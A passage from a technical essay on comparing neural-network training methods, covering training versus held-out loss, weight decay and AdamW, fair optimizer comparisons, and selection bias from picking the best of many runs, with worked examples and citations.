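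Both differences have to be larger than the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the final loss over five seeds in a small language-model experiment. With that much variation, a difference of 0.01 between two single runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Worse on the training data, better on the test

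In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on ImageNet with and without weight decay, using neither augmentation nor dropout. The table gives accuracy in percent, with training accuracy in place of training loss.

| | Training | Test, end of run | Test, best point of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 | 72.57 |
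| Without weight decay | 99.53 | 59.80 | 63.16 |

Weight decay raised the training error by 8.9 points but shrank the gap between training and test error by 16.3 points, so the test error fell by 7.4 points. Weight decay may have led to a network that generalizes better, or it may only have slowed the fitting, so that the run ended before the network had overfit as much. If it only slowed the fitting, the run without weight decay should reach a test error just as low when stopped early.

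The last column gives a partial answer. Even at its best point, the run without weight decay reached only 63.16%, and this figure is biased upward because Zhang and colleagues used the test set to choose that point. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not a fair substitute for a complete shorter run.

A run without weight decay would settle the question if it used a shorter but complete schedule, a retuned learning rate and a length chosen on a validation set. If its accuracy reached about 67%, early stopping could explain the original difference, but if it stayed near 63%, weight decay would have an effect that early stopping can't reproduce. The length of the run with weight decay should be chosen the same way, since its accuracy also peaked before the end.

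Another pair of runs in the same study, both with augmentation, avoids this difficulty. Adding dropout and weight decay hardly changed training accuracy (92.33% without them, 92.18% with them) but raised test accuracy from 72.95% to 77.84%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

### How to measure training loss

The training loss printed during a run is usually unsuitable for such comparisons. The documentation of Keras, a library for training networks, gives two reasons why it can be much higher than the test loss. Dropout and penalties on the weights are active during training but not during testing. The printed loss is also an average over all the batches of an epoch, including the early ones, when the network was worse than at the end.

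This average can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A's loss falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 during an epoch and method B's falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.7. The program prints 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, although A's loss is 0.1 lower at the end. If A's held-out loss at the end is 0.65, using the printed value gives a gap between held-out and training loss of −0.15 instead of 0.05.

Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, distorts the printed loss in another way. It lowers the target probability for the right class and spreads the difference over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. Even a network that outputs exactly these probabilities has a smoothed loss of

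$$-0.91\ln 0.91-9\times 0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.50$$

The smoothed network's ordinary cross-entropy is only $-\ln 0.91\approx 0.09$. A network trained without smoothing that gives the right class a probability of 0.80 has a printed loss of 0.22, so it would appear better even though its probabilities are less accurate. Ordinary cross-entropy still puts the smoothed network at a slight disadvantage, because its training did not reward probabilities above 0.91, so it helps to report training accuracy as well.

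Measuring training loss in a way that is comparable across methods takes one extra evaluation after training. The researcher draws one random sample of training examples and uses it for every method. Each final network is run on this sample with dropout and augmentation off, and its loss is calculated as for the held-out data, without any penalty term. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.005 for the mean loss. Using the same sample cancels part of this error when comparing two networks, because a hard example tends to raise the loss of both.

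The networks should also be at the same point in training, preferably the end of a complete schedule. Kim and colleagues found that training and validation loss both fell much more slowly at first with strong weight decay than with weak weight decay, but then dropped quickly and ended lower. Someone comparing the two runs halfway through would have chosen the wrong one by either measure.

### Random labels and adaptive optimizers

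Zhang and colleagues showed that training accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a network will generalize. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so there was nothing to learn that could help with new images. With the same hyperparameters, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

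The network can memorize the whole training set, so an inability to memorize cannot explain its good results on real labels. Two optimizers could therefore both fit the training data perfectly but produce networks with very different test accuracy, and training loss would not show the difference.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a task where this happens. Every example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with slightly more positive examples than negative ones. The first input feature equals the label, two more are always 1, and a few others are 1 only for that one example. On new examples, only the first feature is useful. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight by its past gradients, give all the features used in training weights of the same size $\tau$. The output for a new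 example is then

$$\tau(y+1+1)$$

which is $3\tau$ for a positive example and $\tau$ for a negative one. Both are above zero, so the model labels every new example positive and gets nearly half of them wrong. SGD gives the first feature a weight close to 1 and the constant features weights close to 0, and it makes no errors. Both solutions have zero training loss.

Wilson and colleagues also reported that adaptive methods did worse on real tasks, even when their training loss was as low or lower. Some of their four tasks support this more than others. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65% and the best adaptive method 9.60%, but the adaptive methods were also worse on the training data by the end of training. That result belongs in the last row of the table of outcomes and points to poor optimization.

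The better evidence came from two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. In one, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out sentences. In the other, Adam reached its best held-out score of 91.11 after 6 epochs, and SGD reached 91.24 after 31. Adam kept improving on the training sentences long after its held-out score peaked, so most of its disadvantage at the end of the run could have come from stopping too late.

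Later tuning weakened the general conclusion that adaptive methods generalize worse. Choi and colleagues closed the CIFAR-10 gap by tuning momentum and $\epsilon$, and in their own setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough for all the optimizers to reach the same test error. They also point out that the constructed task leaves out $\epsilon$, which can make Adam behave like SGD with momentum. Wilson and colleagues had chosen their CIFAR-10 settings by training loss, but choosing them on a validation set instead made no difference. Choi and colleagues did not repeat the grammar experiments, which are the strongest evidence for a difference in generalization. Adaptive methods can generalize worse, but the CIFAR-10 result is not evidence that they generally do.

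### When every token is new

In ordinary language-model pretraining, the model sees each piece of text once, and training loss and held-out loss nearly coincide. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) gives the reason. Let $w_t$ be the weights before step $t$ and $x_t$ the next batch. The batch has had no influence on the weights, so it is as new to the model as any test data, and its expected loss is

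$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_t;x_t)\mid w_t\big]=L_{\text{test}}(w_t)$$

When a model trains on each text only once, the loss that the program calculates on each batch before updating the weights is a held-out loss. Averaging it over recent batches reduces the noise and adds only a small delay. If one optimizer has a lower training loss in this setting, it will also have a lower test loss on the same kind of text.

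Regularization that works by shrinking the gap between training and test performance can barely help when a model trains for only one epoch. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models pretrained without dropout had a lower loss, did better on grammar tests and answered questions better after fine-tuning.

The argument fails if the training text contains many duplicates, or if training and testing use different data or measure different things. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which a speech recognizer's training loss fell from 23.8 to 10.3 over 900 steps of fine-tuning, while its word error rate on held-out speech rose from 4.86% to 65.5% by step 800. The paper calls this a failure to generalize. But one pass through the data took 1,250 steps, so repeated examples during fine-tuning are an unlikely cause. A mismatch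 between the training loss and the task seems more likely.

### When data repeat

The check matters again when a model sees the same text many times, which may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. They limited the data to 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. For the model with 300 million weights, more epochs always lowered the training loss, but the validation loss eventually rose.

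Training loss also helped them explain why the largest model did worse than one with 600 million weights. When they trained all the models for four epochs, training loss fell steadily with size while validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting. Validation loss alone would not have ruled out the possibility that the larger model was harder to optimize. Larger models did better again when weight decay was tuned for each size, with values up to 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

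Min (2026) used the same comparison in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* to find out why some batch sizes work better than others. A model with 1.5 billion weights trained on repeated passes through 1 billion tokens, in batches of 16, 64 or 512 sequences. Early on, batches of 512 gave a higher training loss than batches of 64 because the model took fewer steps per epoch. Later they gave a lower training loss, but their validation loss was still higher. Poor optimization therefore explained the higher validation loss early in the run, and a larger gap between training and validation loss explained it later. Batches of 16 also ended with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64.

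Early stopping did not eliminate the difference. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size, and the best validation loss was still 3.124 for batches of 512 and 2.977 for batches of 64. Min suggests that the noisier gradients of small batches act as regularization. Consistent with this explanation, cutting the documents into new sequences every epoch, which adds variety without changing the batch size, lowered the loss by 0.060 for batches of 512 but only 0.006 for batches of 64.

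When data is repeated, training every model for the same number of epochs can also favor one model over another. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew. At 15 epochs, the smallest model would still be improving and the largest would be well past its best. A fairer comparison trains each method for its own best number of epochs, then uses the training losses to see why one does better.

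Researchers can also express a smaller gap as an equivalent amount of data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training loss on text with randomly hidden tokens. They estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### What the comparison can miss

A training loss near zero does not prove that overfitting has done harm. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' best network classified every training image correctly and still reached 89.31% accuracy on the test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why such a perfect fit can be harmless, which older theories of learning do not easily explain. To show harm, a researcher needs evidence that the held-out result got worse as the fit improved, or that a run with less fitting does better.

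A model can become more useful even while its test loss rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that an ordinary language model with 1 billion weights, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, kept improving on benchmarks after its validation loss started to rise. This can happen because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer has the lowest loss. If the right answer has a loss of 2.0 and the wrong one 1.9, the model chooses wrongly. If further training raises these losses to 2.5 and 3.0, the model chooses correctly, although its loss on the right answer has risen.

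With longer training, validation loss can worsen before benchmark scores do. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and benchmark scores began to fall after about 30,000. Kim and colleagues found that benchmark results peaked at about twice as many epochs as validation loss. The two measures usually agree better when used to compare methods. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models with a lower validation loss than the baseline also had a higher average benchmark score, though the order of the seven was not exactly the same on both measures. It is safest to report both and to choose the stopping point by the measure that matters for the intended use.

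Training loss also can't reveal contamination, where test items have leaked into the training data. Suppose a network scores 100% on its training questions and 60% on new ones. If half of the test questions were in the training data, it scores 80% on the test, and the gap appears to be 20 points instead of 40, just as it would if the network generalized better. Detecting contamination requires searching the training data for test items or using a new test.

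### Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set

In reinforcement learning, each policy collects its own data, so two methods' training losses are computed on different examples. A low loss can also be a sign of failure. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal and never reaches it, a network that predicts zero reward everywhere has no error. The closest equivalent to comparing training loss with test accuracy is comparing rewards on training tasks with rewards on held-out tasks.

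*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) shows that training scores can be only loosely related to later performance. An agent had to reach any chosen square of an 8-by-8 grid from any other within 16 moves. Dash trained it with 20 seeds for 500 episodes each, then tested every pair of start and goal without random moves. Success ranged from 0.27 to 0.46 during training and from 0.26 to 0.67 in the evaluation. Two seeds with similar training success, 0.39 and 0.41, scored 0.67 and 0.26 in the evaluation. Over all 20 seeds, the correlation between training and evaluation success was about 0.51, so training success accounted for about a quarter of the variation in evaluation scores.

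The evaluation used the same goals as training, so this difference is not a generalization gap in the usual sense. Part of it arises because Dash averaged training success over all 500 episodes, including early ones in which the agent moved almost entirely at random. But even over the last 100 episodes, the same two seeds had similar training success, at 0.53 and 0.49.

Two other differences may explain the rest. The weights kept changing during those 100 episodes, while the evaluation tested only the final weights. The agent also still made some random moves in training, which could free it from a loop. In the evaluation it always made the move it rated best, so it stayed in any loop it entered, and Dash found many such loops.

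To measure generalization in this setting, a researcher would exclude some goals from training, say 10 of the 64 squares. After training, the researcher would test the final policy on both the training goals and the excluded ones, with random moves turned off. The gap would be the difference between the two success rates. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and different excluded squares would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

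## Why is weight decay sometimes left out of a comparison?

Most recipes for large language models include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, but some careful comparisons of optimizers turn it off for every method. This choice can change the ranking. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained the image classifier ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers. Adam was more accurate than SGD without weight decay (93.63% to 92.95%) but less accurate with it (94.66% to 95.14%).

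Chance is unlikely to explain why SGD went from 0.68 percentage points behind to 0.48 points ahead, a change of 1.16 points. In Jordan's experiments, single runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Even if each of the four scores came from a single run, the noise in that change would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points.

### Two formulas under one name

The older way to keep weights small is to add an L2 penalty to the loss. The penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, or $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights, and its gradient is $\lambda w$. An SGD step then becomes

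$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(g+\lambda w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta g$$

The right-hand side is weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 and then takes the usual step. For plain SGD, the penalty and the decay are therefore the same, and many software libraries call both weight decay.

For Adam they are different. With an L2 penalty, Adam includes $\lambda w$ in both of its running averages:

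$$g'=g+\lambda w,\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g',\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g'^2$$

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

The division by $\sqrt v$ rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, which calculates $m$ and $v$ from $g$ alone and shrinks the weights separately:

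$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda w$$

To see the difference, suppose two weights both equal 1. Their gradients average zero over time, but their typical size is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty adds only 0.01 to each gradient, so $\sqrt v$ stays close to 10 and 0.1. The table shows how the weights shrink at a learning rate of 0.001.

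| | Weight with gradients of 10 | Weight with gradients of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2, shrinkage per step | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| AdamW, shrinkage per step | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Adam with L2, left after 10,000 steps | 99% | 37% |
| AdamW, left after 10,000 steps | 90% | 90% |

Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks the second weight a hundred times as fast as the first, while AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. No other choice of $\lambda$ would make Adam's two rates equal, because changing $\lambda$ multiplies both by the same factor. Loshchilov and Hutter proved this in general for optimizers that scale different weights differently.

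In their image classification experiments, Adam's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, with decoupled decay than with the penalty. They suggest this is one reason Adam had a reputation for generalizing worse than SGD. Common libraries offered only the penalty, which works as intended for SGD but much less well for Adam. An older comparison that gave both optimizers "the same weight decay" may therefore have put Adam at a disadvantage.

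### The same value is a different treatment

Even with decoupled decay, optimizers with the same $\lambda$ decay the weights at different rates if their learning rates $\eta$ differ, because AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. For example, if two optimizers use $\lambda=0.1$ with learning rates of 0.02 and 0.001, decay shrinks the first network's weights by 0.2% per step and the second's by 0.01%. After 5,000 steps, almost nothing would remain of the first network's initial weights, but 61% would remain of the second's.

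The product $\eta\lambda$ also affects how fast the weights change direction. Suppose each update has length $\eta u$ and is roughly perpendicular to the current weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, the update adds $\eta^2u^2$ to the squared length of the weights, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two effects balance when

$$\|w\|^2=\frac{\eta u^2}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{\eta u}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

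At this balance, each step changes the weights by a fraction $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ of their length, which is 6.3% and 1.4% for the two optimizers in the example. Kosson and colleagues analyzed this state in 2023 under the name rotational equilibrium, according to *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026). If a researcher matched $\eta\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, both optimizers would turn the weights at the same rate once they reached the balance. But they move the weights in different directions, and a rate that suits one may be too fast for the other.

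Papers also use two conventions for $\lambda$. In the original AdamW, $\lambda$ directly sets the fraction of each weight removed per step, scaled by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate. Most later versions multiply $\lambda$ by the full learning rate, as in the formula above. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a value of 0.0001 in the original convention corresponds to the typical 0.01 or 0.1 in the other. Copying a $\lambda$ of 0.1 into software that follows the original convention would remove a tenth of every weight at each step.

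### Decay as a hidden learning-rate schedule

In many networks, weight decay does something quite different from what the penalty suggests. These networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of the layer before them to a fixed average and spread. If someone doubles all the weights of the earlier layer, its outputs double too, and the normalization cancels the change. The layer is scale-invariant: for any positive number $\alpha$,

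$$L(\alpha w)=L(w)$$

Making the weights smaller therefore places no limit on what the layer can compute. It still affects training, because the gradient depends on the length of the weights. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, since a change of a given size now matters half as much in proportion. Suppose the weights have length 1, the gradient has length 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. An SGD step has length 0.05, or 5% of the weights. If the weights have length 2, the gradient has length 0.25 and the step has length 0.025, which is only 1.25% of the weights. The size of an SGD step relative to the weights is thus proportional to

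$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

which researchers call the effective learning rate.

Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls during training because the weights grow. Changing only the length of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and every SGD step makes them slightly longer. Weight decay counteracts this growth. Van Laarhoven pointed out this effect in 2017, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured it in the first layer of ResNet32. The effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs without decay, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled reductions of the learning rate.

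They then tested whether this explains the better accuracy. Every layer of their network except the last used normalization. Applying decay only to the last layer, the only place where it could limit the network in the traditional sense, made little difference, while applying it only to the other layers gave most of the benefit. They also trained without decay but rescaled the weights after each epoch to the lengths they had in a run with decay. The rescaling itself cannot change the network's predictions, but training with it closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy.

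Switching off decay in such a network therefore in effect adds a second, unintended learning-rate schedule. This schedule differs between optimizers because they lengthen the weights at different speeds. For Adam and Muon, the length of an update hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the relative step is proportional to $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Two optimizers with the same nominal schedule can thus have very different effective schedules.

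Decay also has another effect on some optimizers, such as K-FAC, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature plus a constant called damping that prevents extreme steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the weights grow without decay, so the damping becomes larger relative to the curvature. If the damping dominates, K-FAC makes little use of the curvature and behaves much like SGD. They also showed that, for one version of K-FAC, decay makes the network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The table shows how much accuracy each optimizer gained from decay on CIFAR-10, in percent. VGG16 was trained without normalization or data augmentation, and ResNet32 was trained with both.

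| Network | Decay | SGD | Adam | K-FAC, first version | K-FAC, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | no | 83.20 | 83.16 | 85.58 | 83.85 |
| VGG16 | yes | 84.87 | 84.12 | 89.60 | 89.81 |
| ResNet32 | no | 92.95 | 93.63 | 93.80 | 93.44 |
| ResNet32 | yes | 95.14 | 94.66 | 95.35 | 95.04 |

On VGG16, weight decay improved the second version of K-FAC by about 6 points and Adam by about 1. This version of K-FAC was 5.7 points better than Adam with decay, but a comparison without decay would have shown a difference of only 0.7 points.

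### Why researchers leave it out

Researchers who want to know how well an optimizer minimizes the training loss have good reason to leave out a penalty, because with one the optimizer minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty instead. Suppose a model has one weight, a loss of $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ with $\lambda=0.1$. The loss alone is lowest at $w=1$, but the sum is lowest at $w=1/1.1\approx0.909$. If optimizer A reaches the minimum of the sum and optimizer B stops at $w=0.95$, B has the lower training loss, 0.0013 to A's 0.0041, even though A was better at minimizing the sum.

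With AdamW, it is even harder to say what the optimizer is minimizing. If the denominators $\sqrt v$ had fixed values $s_i$, AdamW would take the same steps, apart from the averaging of gradients, as Adam with those denominators on the loss plus the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_iw_i^2$$

This follows from a result by Loshchilov and Hutter. The two weights from the earlier example shrink equally fast, but the first counts a hundred times as much as the second in this penalty. In real training the denominators keep changing, so there is no fixed objective on which to compare AdamW with another optimizer. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives every optimizer the same objective.

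Omitting decay also saves compute. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) studied why Adam beats SGD on some tasks and loses on others. They left out weight decay because it is a confounder and because tuning it would greatly enlarge the search. For one small language model alone, they tried 6 learning rates, 4 momentum values and 4 batch sizes, or 96 runs per optimizer. Trying four values of weight decay as well would have raised this to 384.

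They mainly found that SGD tends to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones. To check whether this depended on leaving out weight decay, they repeated part of the study with decoupled weight decay on a language model and a vision transformer. The advantage again shifted from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew, although the final training loss was higher with decay than without.

The check is good evidence for the direction of the shift but weaker evidence for its size. For the language model, it used only one strength of decay, a shrinkage of 0.0001 per step, and two batch sizes, which are too few to find where the ranking of the optimizers reverses. The same shrinkage per step also has very different effects at the two sizes, because training on a billion tokens takes about 3,800 steps with the larger batches and 244,000 with the smaller ones. At full strength, the decay would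 remove about a third of an initial weight in the first case and practically all of it in the second. The higher training loss may therefore come from a badly chosen decay strength, or from the coarser grid of learning rates in the repeated runs, rather than from decay in general.

Everett and colleagues left out weight decay to limit confounding factors when they studied how the learning rate should change as language models get wider. They trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, using three types of optimizer and four ways of scaling the initial weights and layer outputs. When they added a small amount of weight decay in a separate set of runs, the loss improved for all four scaling methods, but the best learning rate changed with width in much the same way as without it.

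That supports their conclusions about scaling, but only for Adam, the only optimizer they checked. It also shows that their main results understate how well these models can do. If weight decay helps one optimizer more than the other, the measured gap between Adam and SGD could be wrong even if the scaling rule for each is right.

Sometimes researchers test decay first and find that it makes little difference. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) studied networks that send each token through only some of their parts. In runs of only 2,000 steps on a billion tokens, decay gave no significant benefit, so the main experiments left it out. With a shrinkage of 0.0001 per step, decay would have removed at most 18% of an initial weight over those 2,000 steps, so a longer run might have given a different result.

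### What a comparison without decay can miss

A ranking of training methods compared without weight decay may not hold for the recipes in use, because people who train models do use weight decay. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama among the language models trained with it.

Weight decay can matter for language models even though they usually have hardly any generalization gap to close, because it can also lower the training loss. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, reported an improvement of about 0.02 nats, and D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the effect with a model of 124 million weights. An improvement of 0.02 is large compared with the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required before they accepted a new setting.

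Weight decay keeps the loss higher for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the curves with and without decay crossed after about 80% of training. D'Angelo and colleagues explain this by the effective learning rate. Decay keeps the weights smaller, so each step is larger relative to them. If the loss is pictured as a valley, larger steps cause more bouncing at first and help only once the learning rate falls.

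They tested this explanation by training without decay on a learning-rate schedule built to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss matched that of the runs with decay throughout training. In principle, then, an optimizer without decay can perform as well if its schedule compensates. But the schedule had an unusual shape, and a researcher who tunes only the peak of a standard schedule would not find it.

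The match held only when the computer stored numbers in 32-bit precision. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 binary digits instead of 24, the runs with the special schedule diverged. Runs with ordinary schedules could diverge too. When the model read 1,024 tokens at a time and trained with a learning rate of 0.001, all three seeds without decay diverged late in training and never recovered. Adding decay, using 32-bit precision, or lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 each prevented this, although the lower rate slowed training.

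Leaving out decay can therefore change the success rate as well as the average loss. If a comparison used a learning rate of 0.001 for every method, AdamW without decay would appear to fail every time, even though lowering the learning rate would have prevented the failures. These results come from small models with only three seeds, but anyone who drops decay from a comparison should at least retune the learning rate and count failed runs again.

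Optimizers also need different amounts of decay. Wen and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. Some of the difference may only reflect the learning rate, because an optimizer with a lower rate needs a larger $\lambda$ to shrink the weights by the same amount. But Kron needed its unusually large value to beat AdamW, so the seemingly fair choice of $\lambda=0.1$ for both would have hidden its advantage.

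Semenov and colleagues saw a similar effect with Muon. A version that applies decay to all the weights did much better than the basic version at all three model sizes they tested. In their experiments with the smallest batches, basic Muon did worse than AdamW, while the version with full decay was the best optimizer after a billion tokens. Decay may not explain the whole difference, because basic Muon also has a separate learning rate for weight matrices and the other version does not. But someone who tested only the basic version would have concluded that Muon was worse than AdamW in this setting.

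### When to judge the effect

The benefit of weight decay appears late in training, so a short trial can give the wrong answer about whether to include it. In an extreme example, Arefin and colleagues used Muon to train a language model with 1.4 billion weights, with decay during the first 44% of the run and none afterwards. When they switched decay off, the loss was 0.26 nats higher than in a run that never had it. Both runs followed the same update rule from then on. The loss of the run with early decay fell below that of the other run 73% of the way through training and ended 0.0275 nats lower.

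Someone who stopped both runs 44% of the way through would have found overwhelming evidence against decay. Stopping early can also mislead in the opposite direction. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the decay made the loss fall faster at first and then level off.

In Arefin and colleagues' experiment, the weights in the run with early decay were 12–16% as long as those in the run without it when the decay ended, and 60–66% as long at the end of training. Because Muon's updates have roughly fixed lengths, the shorter weights meant larger relative steps long after the decay had stopped. To test whether these larger steps caused the improvement, the researchers recorded the relative step sizes in a smaller model, with and without early decay. They then trained new models with weights of constant length, using the recorded step sizes. Across three seeds, the step sizes from the run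 with early decay gave a loss about 0.022 nats lower than those from the run without it, compared with a difference of 0.017 in the original pair. Relative step size alone could therefore reproduce the benefit, although this does not rule out other effects of decay.

The timing of decay mattered too. For models with up to 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first tenth of training lowered the final loss, while the same amount starting at the 60% mark raised it. In five pairs of runs with a model of 162 million weights, a short early period of decay gave a loss 0.017 nats lower than no decay and 0.007 nats lower than the best constant value tested. A comparison that tunes only a constant $\lambda$ can therefore miss some of the benefit of decay.

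The best value also depends on how long and on what data the model trains. Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best decay got smaller as the number of updates grew. When data repeat, decay also helps limit overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 3.0 and measured how much repetition harms the model. This measure changed by a factor of 29 across that range, but by only 5% when the training data were switched to another collection of web text. The strongest decay caused the least overfitting but also raised the loss for a single pass through the data. A value tuned on fresh text may therefore be far too small for a model that trains on the same text ten times.

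### None, shared or separately tuned

A comparison can leave out weight decay for every optimizer, give them all the same value, or tune the value separately for each. Let $S_A(\lambda)$ be method A's average score with weight decay $\lambda$ when its other settings are well tuned. The first protocol estimates $S_A(0)$, the second estimates $S_A$ at the shared value, and the third estimates $S_A$ at the value tuned for A.

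| Protocol | What it estimates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | $S_A(0)-S_B(0)$ | Which optimizer does better without decay? |
| One shared value | $S_A(\lambda)-S_B(\lambda)$ | What happens if someone switches optimizers and leaves the decay as it is? |
| Separately tuned | $\max_\lambda S_A(\lambda)-\max_\lambda S_B(\lambda)$ | Which optimizer gives the better result with a full recipe? |

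The results without decay and with separate tuning differ by how much more one optimizer gains from decay than the other:

$$\big[\max_\lambda S_A(\lambda)-S_A(0)\big]-\big[\max_\lambda S_B(\lambda)-S_B(0)\big]$$

In the ResNet32 experiment, SGD gained 2.19 points from its weight decay and Adam gained 1.03 from its own. The difference of 1.16 points was larger than Adam's lead without decay, so SGD moved ahead. If both had gained 2 points, leaving out decay would not have affected the comparison.

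Leaving weight decay out makes sense in research on how optimizers work, such as how batch size affects Adam and SGD. It is then clear what each method was minimizing, and there is one less setting to tune. But a comparison without decay is a poor basis for advice on which optimizer to use, especially for people who will train with decay.

Using the same weight decay value for every optimizer is the hardest choice to justify when testing which optimizer is better. The value often comes from the older method's recipe, which gives that method an advantage. The researcher also has to decide whether to share the coefficient $\lambda$ or its product with the learning rate, $\eta\lambda$, and these choices can favor different optimizers. The comparison is still useful to a team that wants to replace its optimizer without retuning anything, as long as the report states which quantity stayed the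 same.

Tuning weight decay separately for each method is the natural choice for deciding which recipe to use, and AlgoPerf follows the same principle by making regularization part of each submission. This requires a larger search, but if the search includes zero decay, then with enough trials a method cannot do worse than it would with decay left out.

Searching over $\eta$ and the product $\eta\lambda$, rather than over $\eta$ and $\lambda$, may reduce the tuning needed. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier with many combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the best ones had a product of roughly 0.005. A researcher who changes the learning rate but leaves $\lambda$ alone moves the product away from this value, and may blame the learning rate for a loss that comes from the changed decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's original AdamW avoids this because its user sets the shrinkage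 per step directly. They found that the best decay then depended much less on the learning rate.

Researchers can also report every score with and without weight decay, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did. If the optimizers rank the same both times, the result is more convincing than either comparison alone. If the ranking changes, the advantage depends on decay, and readers can use the result that matches their own training recipe. When two full comparisons would take too much compute, researchers can run the one with decay on just a few important settings. It still has to include all the optimizers, because testing only one can't show whether the ranking changes.

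## What goes wrong when the best result is picked from many runs?

Researchers tuning a training method do many runs and keep the best one. Repeating that run with a new seed usually gives a lower score, because the best run in a search tends to come from good luck as well as good settings. This selection bias grows with the size of the search, and AI agents now run searches with thousands of trials.

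### How lucky is the best run?

Suppose the scores of $n$ runs of one configuration follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of them has an expected score of

$$\mu+c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of runs. The last column of the table converts this to accuracy for a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, about what Jordan measured for fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

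| Runs | Best run above the average, in standard deviations | In points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.58 |

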